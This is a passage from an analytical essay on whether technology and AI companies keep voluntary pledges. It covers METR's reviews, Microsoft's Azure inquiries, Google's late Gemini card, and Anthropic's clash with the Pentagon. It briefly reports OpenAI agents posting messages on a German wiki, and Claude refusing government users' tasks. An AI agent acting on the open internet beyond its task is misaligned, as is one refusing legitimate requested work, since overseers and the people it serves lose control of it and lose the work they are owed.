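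The AI record partly fits this prediction. In its reviews of October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, and by the last review most of its best evidence was secret. But METR also published serious criticisms, which was unexpected given GNI's record. It probably did so because it had the right to publish in its own name. Where AI reviewers keep that right, the public will probably continue to hear about weak arguments and missing evidence, even when the overall verdict is favourable.

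Six companies promised to hire auditors under the September 2026 White House accord. These auditors will report to company boards, so GNI may be a better guide to them than METR is. Anthropic describes the accord as a pledge to work with external "auditors or evaluators", so it could perhaps count its work with METR, SecureBio or Accenture towards the pledge. A company that hires a conventional auditor instead could honour the accord without making any of the findings public. If any of the six publishes an auditor's report that finds its controls inadequate, that will count against the prediction from GNI.

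## Who finds the broken pledges

The public has learned of most apparent breaches from people whom no framework had appointed to look for them. A company can keep an auditor's report private, but it has less control over what its employees tell a newspaper. Somebody leaks a document or runs a test, and a newspaper or campaign group publishes the result. Staff, investors or lawmakers then demand an explanation, and the company responds. Yahoo's troubles over Shi Tao followed roughly this course, but began with a court verdict rather than a leak. A leak exposed Dragonfly, Google's plan for a censored Chinese search engine, and outside researchers found the messages that OpenAI's agents had left on a German wiki.

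Secrecy probably exaggerates this pattern. If a GNI assessor finds a serious breach, the company and GNI's committee hear about it but the public may not, so we can't conclude that assessors find less than journalists do. However, Microsoft, one of GNI's founders, reviewed the same customer before and after journalists published their evidence, so we can see what the journalists added.

### Microsoft's two reviews

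By the spring of 2025, some Microsoft employees had become alarmed at media reports that the Israeli military was using the company's cloud and AI services in the war in Gaza. Microsoft interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm, which it did not name. On 15 May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. It acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers.

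The pressure continued after the announcement. In July, 60 investors asked Microsoft to review how it monitors customers who misuse its AI tools. They could embarrass the board, but they couldn't outvote it because their $80 million of shares amounted to less than 0.003% of a company worth more than $3 trillion.

On 6 August the Guardian and two partners published an investigation based on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Unit 8200, an Israeli military unit similar to the US National Security Agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent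 to about 200 million hours of audio, though the reporters couldn't tell how much belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used its recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza, and several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives.

Microsoft replied that it had never known of any such surveillance, even from the outside review it had commissioned. The Israeli military denied having worked with Microsoft to store or process data.

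Nine days later Microsoft opened a second review under the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September, about seven weeks after the investigation appeared, its president, Brad Smith, told staff that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry. The reviewers had found evidence that the ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands, which is hard to reconcile with the military's denial. AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reported that the review had determined that Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance. Smith's *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* was more cautious, citing only evidence that "supports elements" of the Guardian's reporting.

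Microsoft promises not to read its customers' content in such investigations, so it and Covington did not open the ministry's files and worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages. Microsoft must have had many of these records during the first review too, but it seems to have lacked a good idea of where to look. The journalists named a unit, a location and a type of file, whereas the May review had mainly been about whether the technology had been used to hurt people. Smith thanked the Guardian and noted that some of its sources "had information we could not access".

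A promise to protect customers' privacy can therefore make it harder to enforce a promise about what customers do. This is less of an excuse for AI developers, since some already scan what users ask their models, as Anthropic does with its classifiers.

### What the exposure achieved

Microsoft disabled the services, but the surveillance may well have continued elsewhere. According to Guardian extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the investigation, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. So Microsoft may have disabled the storage after the recordings had been moved.

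In October 2025 Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups wrote to Microsoft, calling on it to suspend any business that was contributing to grave abuses by the Israeli military (Human Rights Watch, *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses*, 2025). Several groups wrote again on 7 May 2026, asking the company to publish its findings. EFF (2026), one of the signatories, complained that Microsoft still hadn't explained exactly which services it had suspended.

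That month the general manager of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, left after an investigation by global management, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) reports that the investigation centered on whether the Israeli office had been open enough with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. A human rights team at headquarters can't review a contract properly if the people who manage it leave out important facts. GNI's members have a similar weakness when a local subsidiary can't tell its parent company about a government order.

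Microsoft promised in August 2025 to share the factual findings of the second review, but its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* devotes only a few paragraphs to them and does not identify the suspended services. The Decoder noticed that it also omits Haimovich's departure. The summary does announce stricter checks before national-security contracts, a review of how Microsoft handles staff security clearances in some countries, and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns about how customers use its technology. None of these steps offers a remedy to the people whose calls the unit recorded, although remedy is one of the three parts of the UN Guiding Principles.

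The customer probably broke Microsoft's rules, but it is less clear that Microsoft broke a pledge. Microsoft's human rights commitments require it to look for risks, and a company can look and still miss one. But its plan to strengthen due diligence in conflict zones suggests that it hadn't looked hard enough. GNI's assessments might not have caught this, because they concentrate on governments that demand users' data, and here the government was the customer.

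### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 and claimed that it beat its rivals by "meaningful margins", but did not publish a system card. Developers usually publish a system card, or model card, with a new model, describing its capabilities, its risks and the tests they ran. Outsiders could therefore notice that the card was missing without a leak.

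On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that Google had already run safety tests. According to TIME, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users only days earlier. Fortune (2025) then described the omission as an apparent breach of promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit.

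A model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It contained little about safety tests, and on 28 April Google added a 17-page document with specific evaluations. This document referred to outside testers without naming them. According to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, Google had also declined to tell Fortune whether Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model. We can't tell whether the press coverage sped up publication, because Google had said it would publish a card when the model left its experimental phase.

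PauseAI, a group campaigning to halt the development of more powerful AI, had its volunteers e-mail their representatives. On 29 August it published an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians, including a former defence secretary, to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accuses the company of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. The signatories asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to say who tests each model and when.

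Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), the company also said that its models undergo rigorous safety checks, including by the AI Security Institute, as part of its development process. TIME learned that Google had given Gemini to the institute only after releasing it, though a reader of the company's first statement could easily have assumed that government experts had tested the model before its release.

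Google did not clearly breach the Seoul text by publishing its test results three weeks late, because the text set no deadline. Critics have a better case on the promise to explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing risks, because journalists asked Google about this in April and got a clear answer only in August. Google could still argue that it did eventually explain. The parliamentarians seem to have understood the problem, since two of their three requests would have replaced vague wording with a definition and a timetable.

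Joseph Miller, PauseAI's British director, told TIME that the letter singled out Google because it was nearby, with DeepMind's headquarters in London, though the group was concerned about other companies too. OpenAI had published the safety report on its Deep Research tool 22 days after launch, the same delay as Google's. OpenAI published no report on GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model", and by late August xAI had published none on Grok 4, released in July. A company's chance of facing lawmakers over a missing report therefore depends partly on where its offices are.

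### Trackers kept by outsiders

Trackers spread attention more evenly because they cover the same questions for every company. In AI Lab Watch, one of the earliest trackers for AI, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman assessed developers' safety efforts. In mid-2024, a year after the first White House commitments, Stein-Perlman judged that the companies had repeatedly fallen short, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. For example, the companies had promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, but OpenAI's scheme excluded problems with its models.

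Stein-Perlman also thought most companies were technically meeting most of their commitments. The commitment on rewards was worded so loosely that even a scheme that left out many of the models' flaws "arguably complies". The finding that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for self-replication was stronger, because the White House text explicitly listed a model's ability to copy itself among the things to test. Meta answered that it tested its models for autonomous hacking, which may be a step towards self-replication but is a different ability.

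The Seoul commitments were easier to check because each signatory had to publish a safety framework by the French summit of February 2025. Just after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that ten of the sixteen signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave six of them an F, and the highest grade, for Anthropic, was a B-. These grades penalised companies for poor quality as well as broken promises. For instance, The Midas Project criticised companies for vague risk thresholds, although the Seoul text had let them choose their own.

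A simpler test is whether a company has published a framework at all. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers twenty companies, so it must include some that joined after Seoul. Twelve had published frameworks, including Meta and xAI, which The Midas Project had marked down. Six had not, among them Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published related documents that METR lists separately. Mistral fails both METR's test and The Midas Project's. It is perhaps the clearest case of a broken AI pledge, because it accepted a deadline for a public document and outsiders couldn't find one.

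Mistral does not seem to have suffered much for this. It was also one of four companies, with Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, that did not answer a survey for the Future of Life Institute's mid-2026 safety index, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The index's seven reviewers grade nine companies mostly on public documents and use the survey to fill some of the gaps. A company that expects a bad grade may reasonably decide that not answering will hurt it no more than answering honestly.

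Trackers work quickly because they look for things that anyone can see. Journalists were asking Google about its missing card within nine days. Unit 8200 had reportedly been storing calls on Azure since 2022, but the public learned of it about three years later, and only because people with inside knowledge talked. People will probably notice AI developers' missing frameworks and late reports as quickly as they noticed Google's missing card, while a test that staff skipped or a threshold that executives quietly ignored could stay hidden for years. Incidents like the wiki posts fall somewhere in between, because an AI agent that misbehaves on the open internet leaves traces that outsiders can find.

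### What employees can safely say

Hidden failures usually become public only when an insider reports them. An OpenAI whistleblower told The Washington Post that the company had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into a single week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," the whistleblower said, as quoted in Transformer. Nobody could have learned this from a system card, which would list the tests whether staff had run them carefully or in a hurry.

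Such employees may lack legal protection. Whistleblower laws often protect people who report crimes or breaches of regulations, and a company that breaks a voluntary pledge may have done neither. An employee could argue that the broken promise deceived the public, which might bring it under the Federal Trade Commission's authority, but few people would want to risk their career on that argument. Laws that protect reports of serious danger, whether or not anyone has broken a rule, would suit AI pledges better.

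Contracts can silence people too. OpenAI's whistleblowing policy had contained very restrictive non-disparagement clauses, which forbade people to criticise the company and made it harder for sources to talk to journalists. After the press reported on the clauses, OpenAI published the full policy. Of the companies assessed in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), only OpenAI had done this. Employees at the others could not cite a public policy on what would happen if they spoke up.

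Microsoft's new reporting channel accepts anonymous concerns, and the company's non-retaliation policy covers people who use it. The channel could stop some abuses sooner than newspaper coverage would. But the reports go to Microsoft, so the public may learn less if employees trust the channel and stop leaking. AI developers with similar channels could limit this loss by publishing how many reports they received and what they did about them.

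### Who pays the watchdogs

This checking costs money, and 2025 was a bad year for groups that work on digital rights. In a statement that Anjum published with GNI's annual report, GNI's chair, Vicky Bowman, said "drastic budget cuts" had affected civil society and academia. The cuts matter inside GNI too, because campaign groups and academics sit on the committee that reviews companies. A group that had lost half its staff would struggle to read a long assessment in three weeks, or to suggest a case that the company would rather avoid.

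Foreign aid fell by almost a quarter in 2025, the largest annual drop on record, according to the *International Impact Report 2025* from ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group. The group called the American cuts particularly devastating and said they had hurt it too. APC's *Annual Report 2025* describes similar pressure on a worldwide network of digital-rights groups. Charities have a reason to stress their difficulties in reports that donors read, but the aid figure comes from the OECD, which compiles governments' aid statistics.

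The number of investigators these cuts removed is harder to estimate. Statewatch's *UN report warns of existential threat to civil liberties* reports that 55% of non-governmental organisations in a February 2025 survey had lost staff, but many of those organisations presumably deliver food or medicine and never investigate technology companies.

The United States also withdrew diplomatic support. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to stop taking part in and funding 66 international organisations, including the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments the United States had helped found in 2011. The coalition received formal notice on 10 February and said it regretted the withdrawal (Freedom Online Coalition, 2026). According to Media Rights Agenda's *United States Formally Withdraws from Freedom Online Coalition* (2026), the administration called the coalition "redundant"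 and "ineffective", and the United States had supplied much of the money and technical help for the coalition's work against internet shutdowns and in defence of digital activists.

The coalition still has 41 member governments. It did not investigate companies, but its projects helped protect the kind of people who notice abuses first. Days before the formal notice, it condemned internet shutdowns in Iran in a statement that the United States did not sign. A telecoms operator that wants to resist a shutdown order is in a weaker position when fewer powerful governments object to the shutdown.

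AI watchdogs may depend less on government aid. METR, for example, has had little trouble raising money. But we can't infer much about the rest from one well-funded organisation. METR is also unusual because it needs developers' cooperation for its most valuable work, while a group like The Midas Project can grade published documents without permission.

Even without a grant, developers can support the people who check them, as Anthropic did when it gave METR free use of its models. Personal ties can also link checkers to developers. Transformer's article on the White House commitments ends by disclosing that its author's partner works at Google DeepMind. The article criticises Google anyway, and the disclosure lets readers judge for themselves, which is harder when a watchdog doesn't disclose its funding or its staff's personal ties.

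OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan to fund the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The authority would coordinate pre-launch tests and incident reports, so it might learn of a broken pledge before journalists do. Its planners cite the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that this arrangement works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and that the AI authority has no such overseer. Companies help fund GNI too, but campaign groups, academics and investors can vote there against a favourable verdict on a member. Unless the new authority gives outsiders a similar vote or lets its staff publish freely, the companies that fund it will control what the public hears.

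## When a government demands otherwise

A government can punish a company for keeping a pledge that newspapers and campaign groups could embarrass it for breaking. Yahoo faced this problem in China when investigators wanted Shi Tao's details. AI developers now face it too. The best-documented demand came from the US Defense Department, which wanted Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use its models.

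### What a state can threaten

Local staff are usually the easiest target. An executive in California can refuse a foreign police order at little personal risk, but the police can arrest the company's country manager the same day. Executives can hardly ask an employee to go to prison for a principle, so the threat of arrest is often enough to make the company comply.

Telecoms operators also depend on licences, because governments assign the radio frequencies that mobile networks need. An operator that loses its frequencies can't move its masts abroad. Websites and apps are harder to seize, so governments block them or slow them down, and the company loses its users in that country. A government that is a customer can cancel its contracts and press other customers to do the same.

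Members of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) promise to obey national law and to respect human rights as far as they can. If a parliament requires operators to keep a copy of every text message, and the police then order one operator to hand over the messages of everyone at a protest, the operator can insist on a written order, try to narrow it and appeal to a court. If the court upholds the order, the operator has to comply, break the law or leave the country. If the operator finds a gap in the law, the government can usually have it closed. Because members have promised to obey the law, the state tends to win these conflicts unless judges are willing to rule against it.

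The joint AI pledges, which are mainly promises of self-restraint, seem to offer even less help against a government that wants a safeguard removed.

### A voting app in Russia and a phone network in Myanmar

On 17 September 2021, the first day of voting in Russia's parliamentary election, Apple and Google removed an app made by allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The app told voters which candidate in their district had the best chance of beating the ruling party. A Russian court had already outlawed Navalny's organisations as extremist, so the government could present its demand to remove the app as ordinary law enforcement. According to press reports at the time, the government also threatened to prosecute Google employees in Russia and named specific people.

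Google had helped found GNI, whose procedures are good at delaying compliance. A three-day delay would have been enough, since voting ended on 19 September. That may be why the authorities threatened named people instead of relying on the courts. Apple, which was not a GNI member, removed the app the same day as Google, so membership made no visible difference.

Telenor, a Norwegian operator that belonged to GNI, had about 18 million customers in Myanmar when the army seized power on 1 February 2021. The new rulers ordered operators to block websites and shut down mobile internet. Telenor published the orders at first, but stopped within two weeks, saying it could no longer do so. In July it agreed to sell the business to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company. It later explained the authorities were pressing it to activate equipment for intercepting communications, which it was unwilling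 to do.

The sale closed in March 2022, and a local partner with reported links to the military took a majority stake. The sale included Telenor's customer records. Campaigners had objected that the records could help the army find its opponents. Telenor replied that it couldn't simply delete them because it had to follow local law and protect its employees.

Telenor arguably kept its promise by leaving rather than switching on the equipment. But its customers ended up with an operator less likely to resist. The company had more power to protect them before the coup, when it could still have kept fewer records.

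### Apple and the locked iPhone

Apple successfully resisted a different government in 2016. That February, a US magistrate judge ordered it to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple publicly refused and challenged the order. In late March, the government dropped the case because someone else had found a way into the phone.

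Apple could argue its case before complying, in a court that might have ruled against the government, and none of its employees faced arrest in the meantime. It was also lucky that the FBI found an alternative, so no higher court ever decided whether the order was lawful. Apple's promise to customers about privacy gave it a reason to fight, but it could do so only because of the courts, and the Russian and Myanmar governments offered companies nothing comparable.

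### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's dispute was also in the United States, but it began with a contract instead of a court order. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the fullest account. The judge, Rita Lin, ruled mostly for Anthropic, but she presented the facts as undisputed except where noted.

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human making the decision.

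That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It objected to autonomous weapons mainly because it didn't think Claude was reliable enough when a mistake could kill someone.

The company argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Suppose an agency can lawfully buy location records from data brokers. Its analysts might have time to study the movements of a few hundred people, while an AI model could profile everyone in a city. If no law forbids this, a contract that allows any lawful use would permit it, but Anthropic's policy did not.

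In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that many other suppliers had never raised them, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause.

If Anthropic refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products could endanger national security systems. Hegseth said the department might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile because together they treat Claude as both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

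The department's choice of the label over an order under the Defense Production Act also mattered for the pledge. An order would have turned a customer's request into a legal command. Anthropic could have sued, but a promise to obey the law would have been an argument for complying. Because the department chose the label, Anthropic could refuse without breaking any law.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) stressed the company's past work for the military, noting that it was the first frontier developer to deploy its models on classified networks. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But according to *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (O'Brien, 2026), he said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand,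 although it was still willing to negotiate.

### The punishment

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the ban prohibited a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

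The formal letter, dated 3 March, was narrower and excluded Anthropic only from contracts involving national security systems. By then the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies had already begun ending their use of Claude.

The government's justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He later added that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic had said the department would have to call it in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. It is reasonable for a commander to worry about having to call a supplier in the middle of a battle.

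The technical warning was much weaker. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down after delivering it to the department's systems. Anthropic therefore couldn't enforce its two limits by technical means, and the department could have broken them without the company knowing.

The department also kept negotiating. On 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency had begun using it. Officials who feared sabotage would be unlikely to do this. The designation looks more like a way to force a concession from Anthropic, or to punish it for refusing.

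### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had used two laws. Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the appeals court in Washington that the department had made a separate designation under each law. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* says this partly explains the different rulings.

Judge Lin, in California, provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March, and the government appealed. On 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism, that the company should have had a chance to respond first, and that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the law he cited. Gellis and Masnick report that she granted a permanent injunction and set the designation aside. But she noted that the department may choose any AI supplier it likes.

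The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, was less sympathetic and in April refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

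On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the department. The majority accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy but found that the department had acted because the company refused a contract term. In the extract printed in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority relies on the order of events. Anthropic had argued for limits since its founding, and the department hired it anyway. Officials acted only after the refusal.

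The majority also thought the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The California record contains an innocent explanation for at least one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

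Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not authorise the designation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading of the law, when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

The majority's timeline is persuasive about why the department stopped buying from Anthropic, but less so about why the government went so much further. A disagreement over one contract explains why the army would change suppliers, but not why the company that makes its boots would also have to. The courts were partly judging different things, since the Washington case concerned the department's own supply chain and the California case included the wider bans.

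For other developers, the D.C. Circuit's distinction between speech and contract terms may matter more than the result. A company has strong legal protection when it publishes an essay against autonomous weapons, but if it puts the same limit in a contract and refuses to remove it, the government may be able to treat the refusal as a security risk. The ruling therefore gives less protection to the more useful kind of promise, since the contract makes the limit binding on the customer.

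On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

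As of early December 2026, Anthropic has defeated one designation and remains subject to the other. The department has not waited for the courts. Its technology chief said that 90% of its classified AI work had already moved away from Anthropic by 10 September (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). The rest was due to move by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Even a complete victory in court would not automatically bring that work back.

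Anthropic's relations with the rest of the government survived, however. Four days after losing in Washington, the company signed the White House accord on AI safety.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of Hegseth's post. It accepted the wording Anthropic had refused, allowing the military to use its models "for all lawful purposes". But it also announced three red lines, which forbid using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions.

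OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* explains how the company plans to enforce its red lines. The military can reach the models only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safety systems, including classifiers that it can update. The company says this will let it verify independently that nobody crosses them. It also argues that its agreement has more guardrails than Anthropic's did, and it asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company (OpenAI, 2026).

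OpenAI has a point. Anthropic had a stricter contract but no way to see whether the military was following it, while OpenAI might notice a violation. Oddly, the department called Anthropic's unenforceable terms a "veto power" and then accepted a supplier with more technical control. This suggests that the department cared a lot about who appeared to be setting the rules.

The weakness is the phrase "all lawful purposes", which The Decoder criticised for leaving the department plenty of leeway. Suppose lawyers at the agency that buys location records conclude that profiling a whole city is legal and therefore isn't the kind of surveillance the contract forbids, but OpenAI's classifiers flag the work. OpenAI would then have to decide whether to block something its customer considers lawful, which would put it in much the same position as Anthropic in February. Amodei was harsher, calling the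 safety layer "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, though he was attacking a competitor hours after losing the customer.

OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did retired military officers, 149 former judges and several technology trade groups. But OpenAI's deal made refusal less effective, because the department had a replacement the same day.

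### Google's abandoned promise

Google had given up a similar promise a year earlier. In 2018 its employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. The company then published principles listing applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. On 4 February 2025 Google published new principles without the list.

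Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, gave the reasons for the new principles in a blog post. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should therefore work together, including on national security. Google still promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

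Wanting to help democracies compete explains why Google might work with the military, but not why it had to drop every specific limit. Anthropic had the same aim, and it supplied the military while keeping two limits. Google's new principles are much harder to break than its old list. A project to build a targeting system would have raised an obvious problem under the old list, but under the new principles the company can say that a human oversees it.

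No known government order forced this change. Google may have wanted military contracts, felt pressure from competitors already pursuing them, or sincerely changed its mind. By the time Hegseth demanded "any lawful use" from every supplier, Google no longer had a published ban on weapons. Outsiders would find it hard to call this a broken pledge, because the company publicly withdrew the promise before anyone could catch a violation.

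### Should companies set these limits at all?

There is a serious argument that Anthropic was wrong to insist. American voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut the Defense Department's budget, but neither can vote out Amodei. Hegseth made this argument when he wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The D.C. Circuit's majority made it more calmly, writing that "in our Republic" the president and the secretary of war must decide how to balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

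People who like Anthropic's limits may underestimate this argument. Another supplier might refuse to let the army use its models to defend an ally, or might demand a phone call before each exception. If five companies each set their own rules, soldiers would have to know which operations each model could be used for. A company's leaders can also be mistaken or self-interested, and there is no public process for correcting them.

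But this argument supports letting the government choose another supplier, which Anthropic never disputed. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch. *An open letter to the Department of War and Congress*, written for technology founders, engineers and investors to sign, describes switching suppliers as what normally happens when two parties can't agree on terms. Hegseth's own remark about many other suppliers also makes it hard to accept that Anthropic held a veto.

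It also matters which part of the government decides. Congress could debate whether AI should profile everyone in a city, and voters could see how their representatives voted. Where Congress hasn't legislated, the "all lawful uses" clause leaves the decision to the department's own lawyers, whose conclusions may be secret. The democratic argument would be much more convincing if a legislature had set the limits. Elections alone don't make it convincing either, since Russia was holding one when it demanded that Apple and Google remove the voting app.

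Hegseth's argument becomes stronger as more companies make the same promise. One supplier that refuses to help with autonomous weapons is only declining some business, but if every capable developer refused, they would together be making military policy. People who want an industry-wide pledge against military uses therefore need to answer his argument, which Anthropic did not need to do because competitors were ready to replace it.

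### How often pledges yield

The digital-rights record suggests that companies abandon voluntary pledges under enough government pressure. The AI cases mostly support this. Google withdrew its promise before any known demand, and OpenAI accepted the department's wording while trying to keep its limits in other ways. Even Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions before refusing to drop the last two.

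Anthropic's refusal still counts against a simple version of the prediction. The company could refuse for some of the same reasons as Apple. It could survive without the customer, and it had courts to appeal to and plenty of public support. The Decoder reported that users pushed Claude to the top of Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT. A developer that depended on military contracts, or whose employees faced arrest, would have found refusing much harder.

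We can therefore expect AI developers to usually yield to governments that can imprison their staff or close their business, and to sometimes refuse governments that can only stop buying from them. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes refusal riskier in the United States, so refusals should become rarer there if the ruling stands.

Companies probably yield to government demands more often than the public cases suggest. Anthropic announced its refusal, but a company that quietly removes a restriction has no reason to publicise it. The Intercept had to sue to obtain military records that showed the Pentagon's close ties with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

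The Global Network Initiative (GNI) has started to work on this problem, and on 12 November 2026 it published "Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence", by its fellow Amy Abdalla. GNI's older procedures would be a sensible starting point for developers, who could also publish how many times governments asked them to weaken a safeguard. The count would have to include requests made in contract negotiations, because the demand on Anthropic was a contract clause and would not have appeared in an ordinary report on government orders.

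Refusing also did more for Anthropic's record than for the public. Anthropic kept its two limits and Telenor avoided switching on the interception equipment, but both governments could turn to someone else. Whether Americans are any safer from AI surveillance now depends largely on OpenAI's red lines. If OpenAI blocks a military use that the department considers lawful and still keeps the contract, that will be better evidence that voluntary limits can work than Anthropic's refusal was.

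## When a pledge costs market access or a competitive lead

Anthropic could survive without the Defense Department's business, but companies find it harder to keep a promise when keeping it would mean losing a whole country's customers or falling behind competitors who never made it. Google and Apple risked losing access to the Chinese market. Anthropic feared losing its place among the leading AI developers, and in February 2026 it withdrew its most demanding promise.

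### Google leaves China and plans to return

In January 2006 Google opened a censored search engine for China at google.cn. Users who searched for the Tiananmen massacre would find little about it, but Google told them when it had removed results. It also kept Gmail and its blogging service off Chinese servers so that the police would have less user data to demand. Google argued that offering a censored search engine served Chinese users better than staying away.

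On 12 January 2010, Google announced that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property and tried to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. It also said it was no longer willing to censor results on google.cn. In March it began sending the site's visitors to its uncensored site in Hong Kong, giving up a market in which it handled roughly a third of searches.

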